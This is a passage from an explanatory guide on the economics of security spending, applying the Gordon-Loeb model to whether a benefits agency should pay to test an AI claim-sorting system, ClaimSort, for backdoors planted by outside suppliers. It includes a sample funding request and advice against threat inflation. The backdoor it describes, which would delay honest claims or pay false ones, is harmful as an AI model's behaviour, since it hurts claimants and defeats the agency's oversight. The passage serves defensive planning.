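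*kE*e^(−*kz*) = 1, so *z* / *E* = ln(*kE*) / (*kE*)

The right-hand side is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is *kE*. Its maximum is 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* equals e. There is little point in spending money if it has little effect, and a small amount is enough if it is very effective.

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of formula, and mathematicians later extended it to many others, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. If ClaimSort had a 5% chance of a compromise costing $60 million, the expected loss would be $3 million and the limit would be 37% of that, about $1.1 million. The limit applies to all security spending against this loss. It is easy to mistake for a target, and *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises 37% as the optimal level.

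The limit can fail when a measure works all at once. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built an example that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, but where the best amount to spend is almost 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. In the extreme case, each dollar removes the same amount of risk, so it makes sense to keep paying until none is left.

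Testing is often a single purchase of this kind. A test that removed 72% of the expected loss would be worth buying for 50% of that loss, even though the price is above the 37% limit. ClaimSort's tests remove only 32% (0.4 × 0.8), so they are worth buying only if they cost less than 32% of the expected loss. Buying them for 35% would satisfy the 37% rule but still lose money.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who responds to defences and also decides how much to invest. The defender's best level of spending is then generally higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model and can approach the entire potential loss. This model would describe a foreign intelligence service better than a fixed probability of attack would.

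An extension by Gordon and colleagues raises the limit by up to 37% of the expected harm to outsiders. For a benefits agency, those outsiders include the claimants, so harm to them should be added only if the $60 million doesn't already include it.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the original model is also static. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends it over several periods and finds that a change in technology could lower the best amount to spend. For instance, if much better backdoor scanners are a year away, the agency might be better off buying less testing now. According to the University of Maryland, Gordon, Loeb and a colleague reply that organisations can keep updating the figures as conditions change.

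The bigger obstacle for an agency is that it doesn't know the probability of a compromise. If that could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the 37% limit ranges from about $22,000 to $2.2 million. The limit may still help rule out a wildly excessive request, but the break-even calculation is more useful for an ordinary one.

### A half-page funding request

The following draft uses the invented figures for ClaimSort.

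> The security team asks for $400,000 and six weeks to check ClaimSort for secret alterations before its planned launch on 1 May. ClaimSort will decide which benefit claims get fast payment, which get an ordinary review and which go to fraud investigation. Someone at one of the outside companies that helped to build it could have altered it to delay honest people's money or pay false claims, and the usual accuracy test might not reveal this. Nobody has found such a change so far. A serious case could cost $60 million, including harm to claimants. The team expects the full tests to catch about four cases in ten, which would make them worth the money if the chance of a serious case is above about 2%. If they catch only two in ten, the figure is about 4%. Nobody knows the true chance. The basic checks alone would cost $50,000, and the team expects them to catch about two cases in ten. Passing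 the tests will not prove that ClaimSort is safe, and clerks will still review every claim it sends to fraud investigation. The team asks the agency to choose the full tests, the basic checks or no tests by 1 March. If the agency chooses no tests, the team asks the authorising official to record the reason.

The request ends with a choice because evidence alone often leaves officials unsure what to do. When Toma and Bell asked federal employees what stopped them from using evidence, one of the most common answers was that they were unsure how to act on it. Including the cheaper option also lets the budget officer compare the options side by side, though the officer may simply choose the lower price.

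A request this close to launch can only draw on money the agency already has, because requests for a future year's budget are due about 18 months ahead.

### How persuasion goes wrong

Exaggeration can work in the short term. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials were especially prone to believe false statements, and linked this to threat inflation, the habit of treating ambiguous claims as certain. A team that says hackers are already planting backdoors in government AI might therefore get its money. But if its evidence is the DeepSeek R1 case, a supplier's expert can explain in a few minutes why that evidence is doubtful, and the agency head may then distrust the team's sound claims as well.

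Exaggerating a threat can also misdirect spending. If the agency head remembers only the Chinese spies in the coding agent story, the agency may exclude Chinese models but leave Subcontractor C's work unreviewed.

An audience can mistake a demonstration for a forecast. The team's altered copy of ClaimSort shows that a backdoor is possible, but the people who planted it had full access and no fear of arrest. The demonstration does not measure how often real attackers try or succeed. Afterwards, the team should return to the break-even figure and ask whether the chance of a successful attack seems higher or lower than 2.1%. The presenter should also say how many attempts failed before the one shown.

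After the tests, officials may take a clean result as proof of safety. Suppose the chance of a compromise was 2.1% beforehand, and the tests catch 40% of compromises and raise no false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance to about 1.3%, which still leaves an expected loss of roughly $760,000. If the agency head hears that ClaimSort "passed" and cancels the clerks' review, claimants could end up less safe than if nobody had tested it.

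A clean result can also hurt next year's funding request, because a budget officer may conclude that tests that found nothing were a waste. Yet testing would break even if it found a compromise in fewer than one system in 100. The agency can instead judge the testers by giving them several copies of ClaimSort, one of them altered, and seeing whether they find the altered one.
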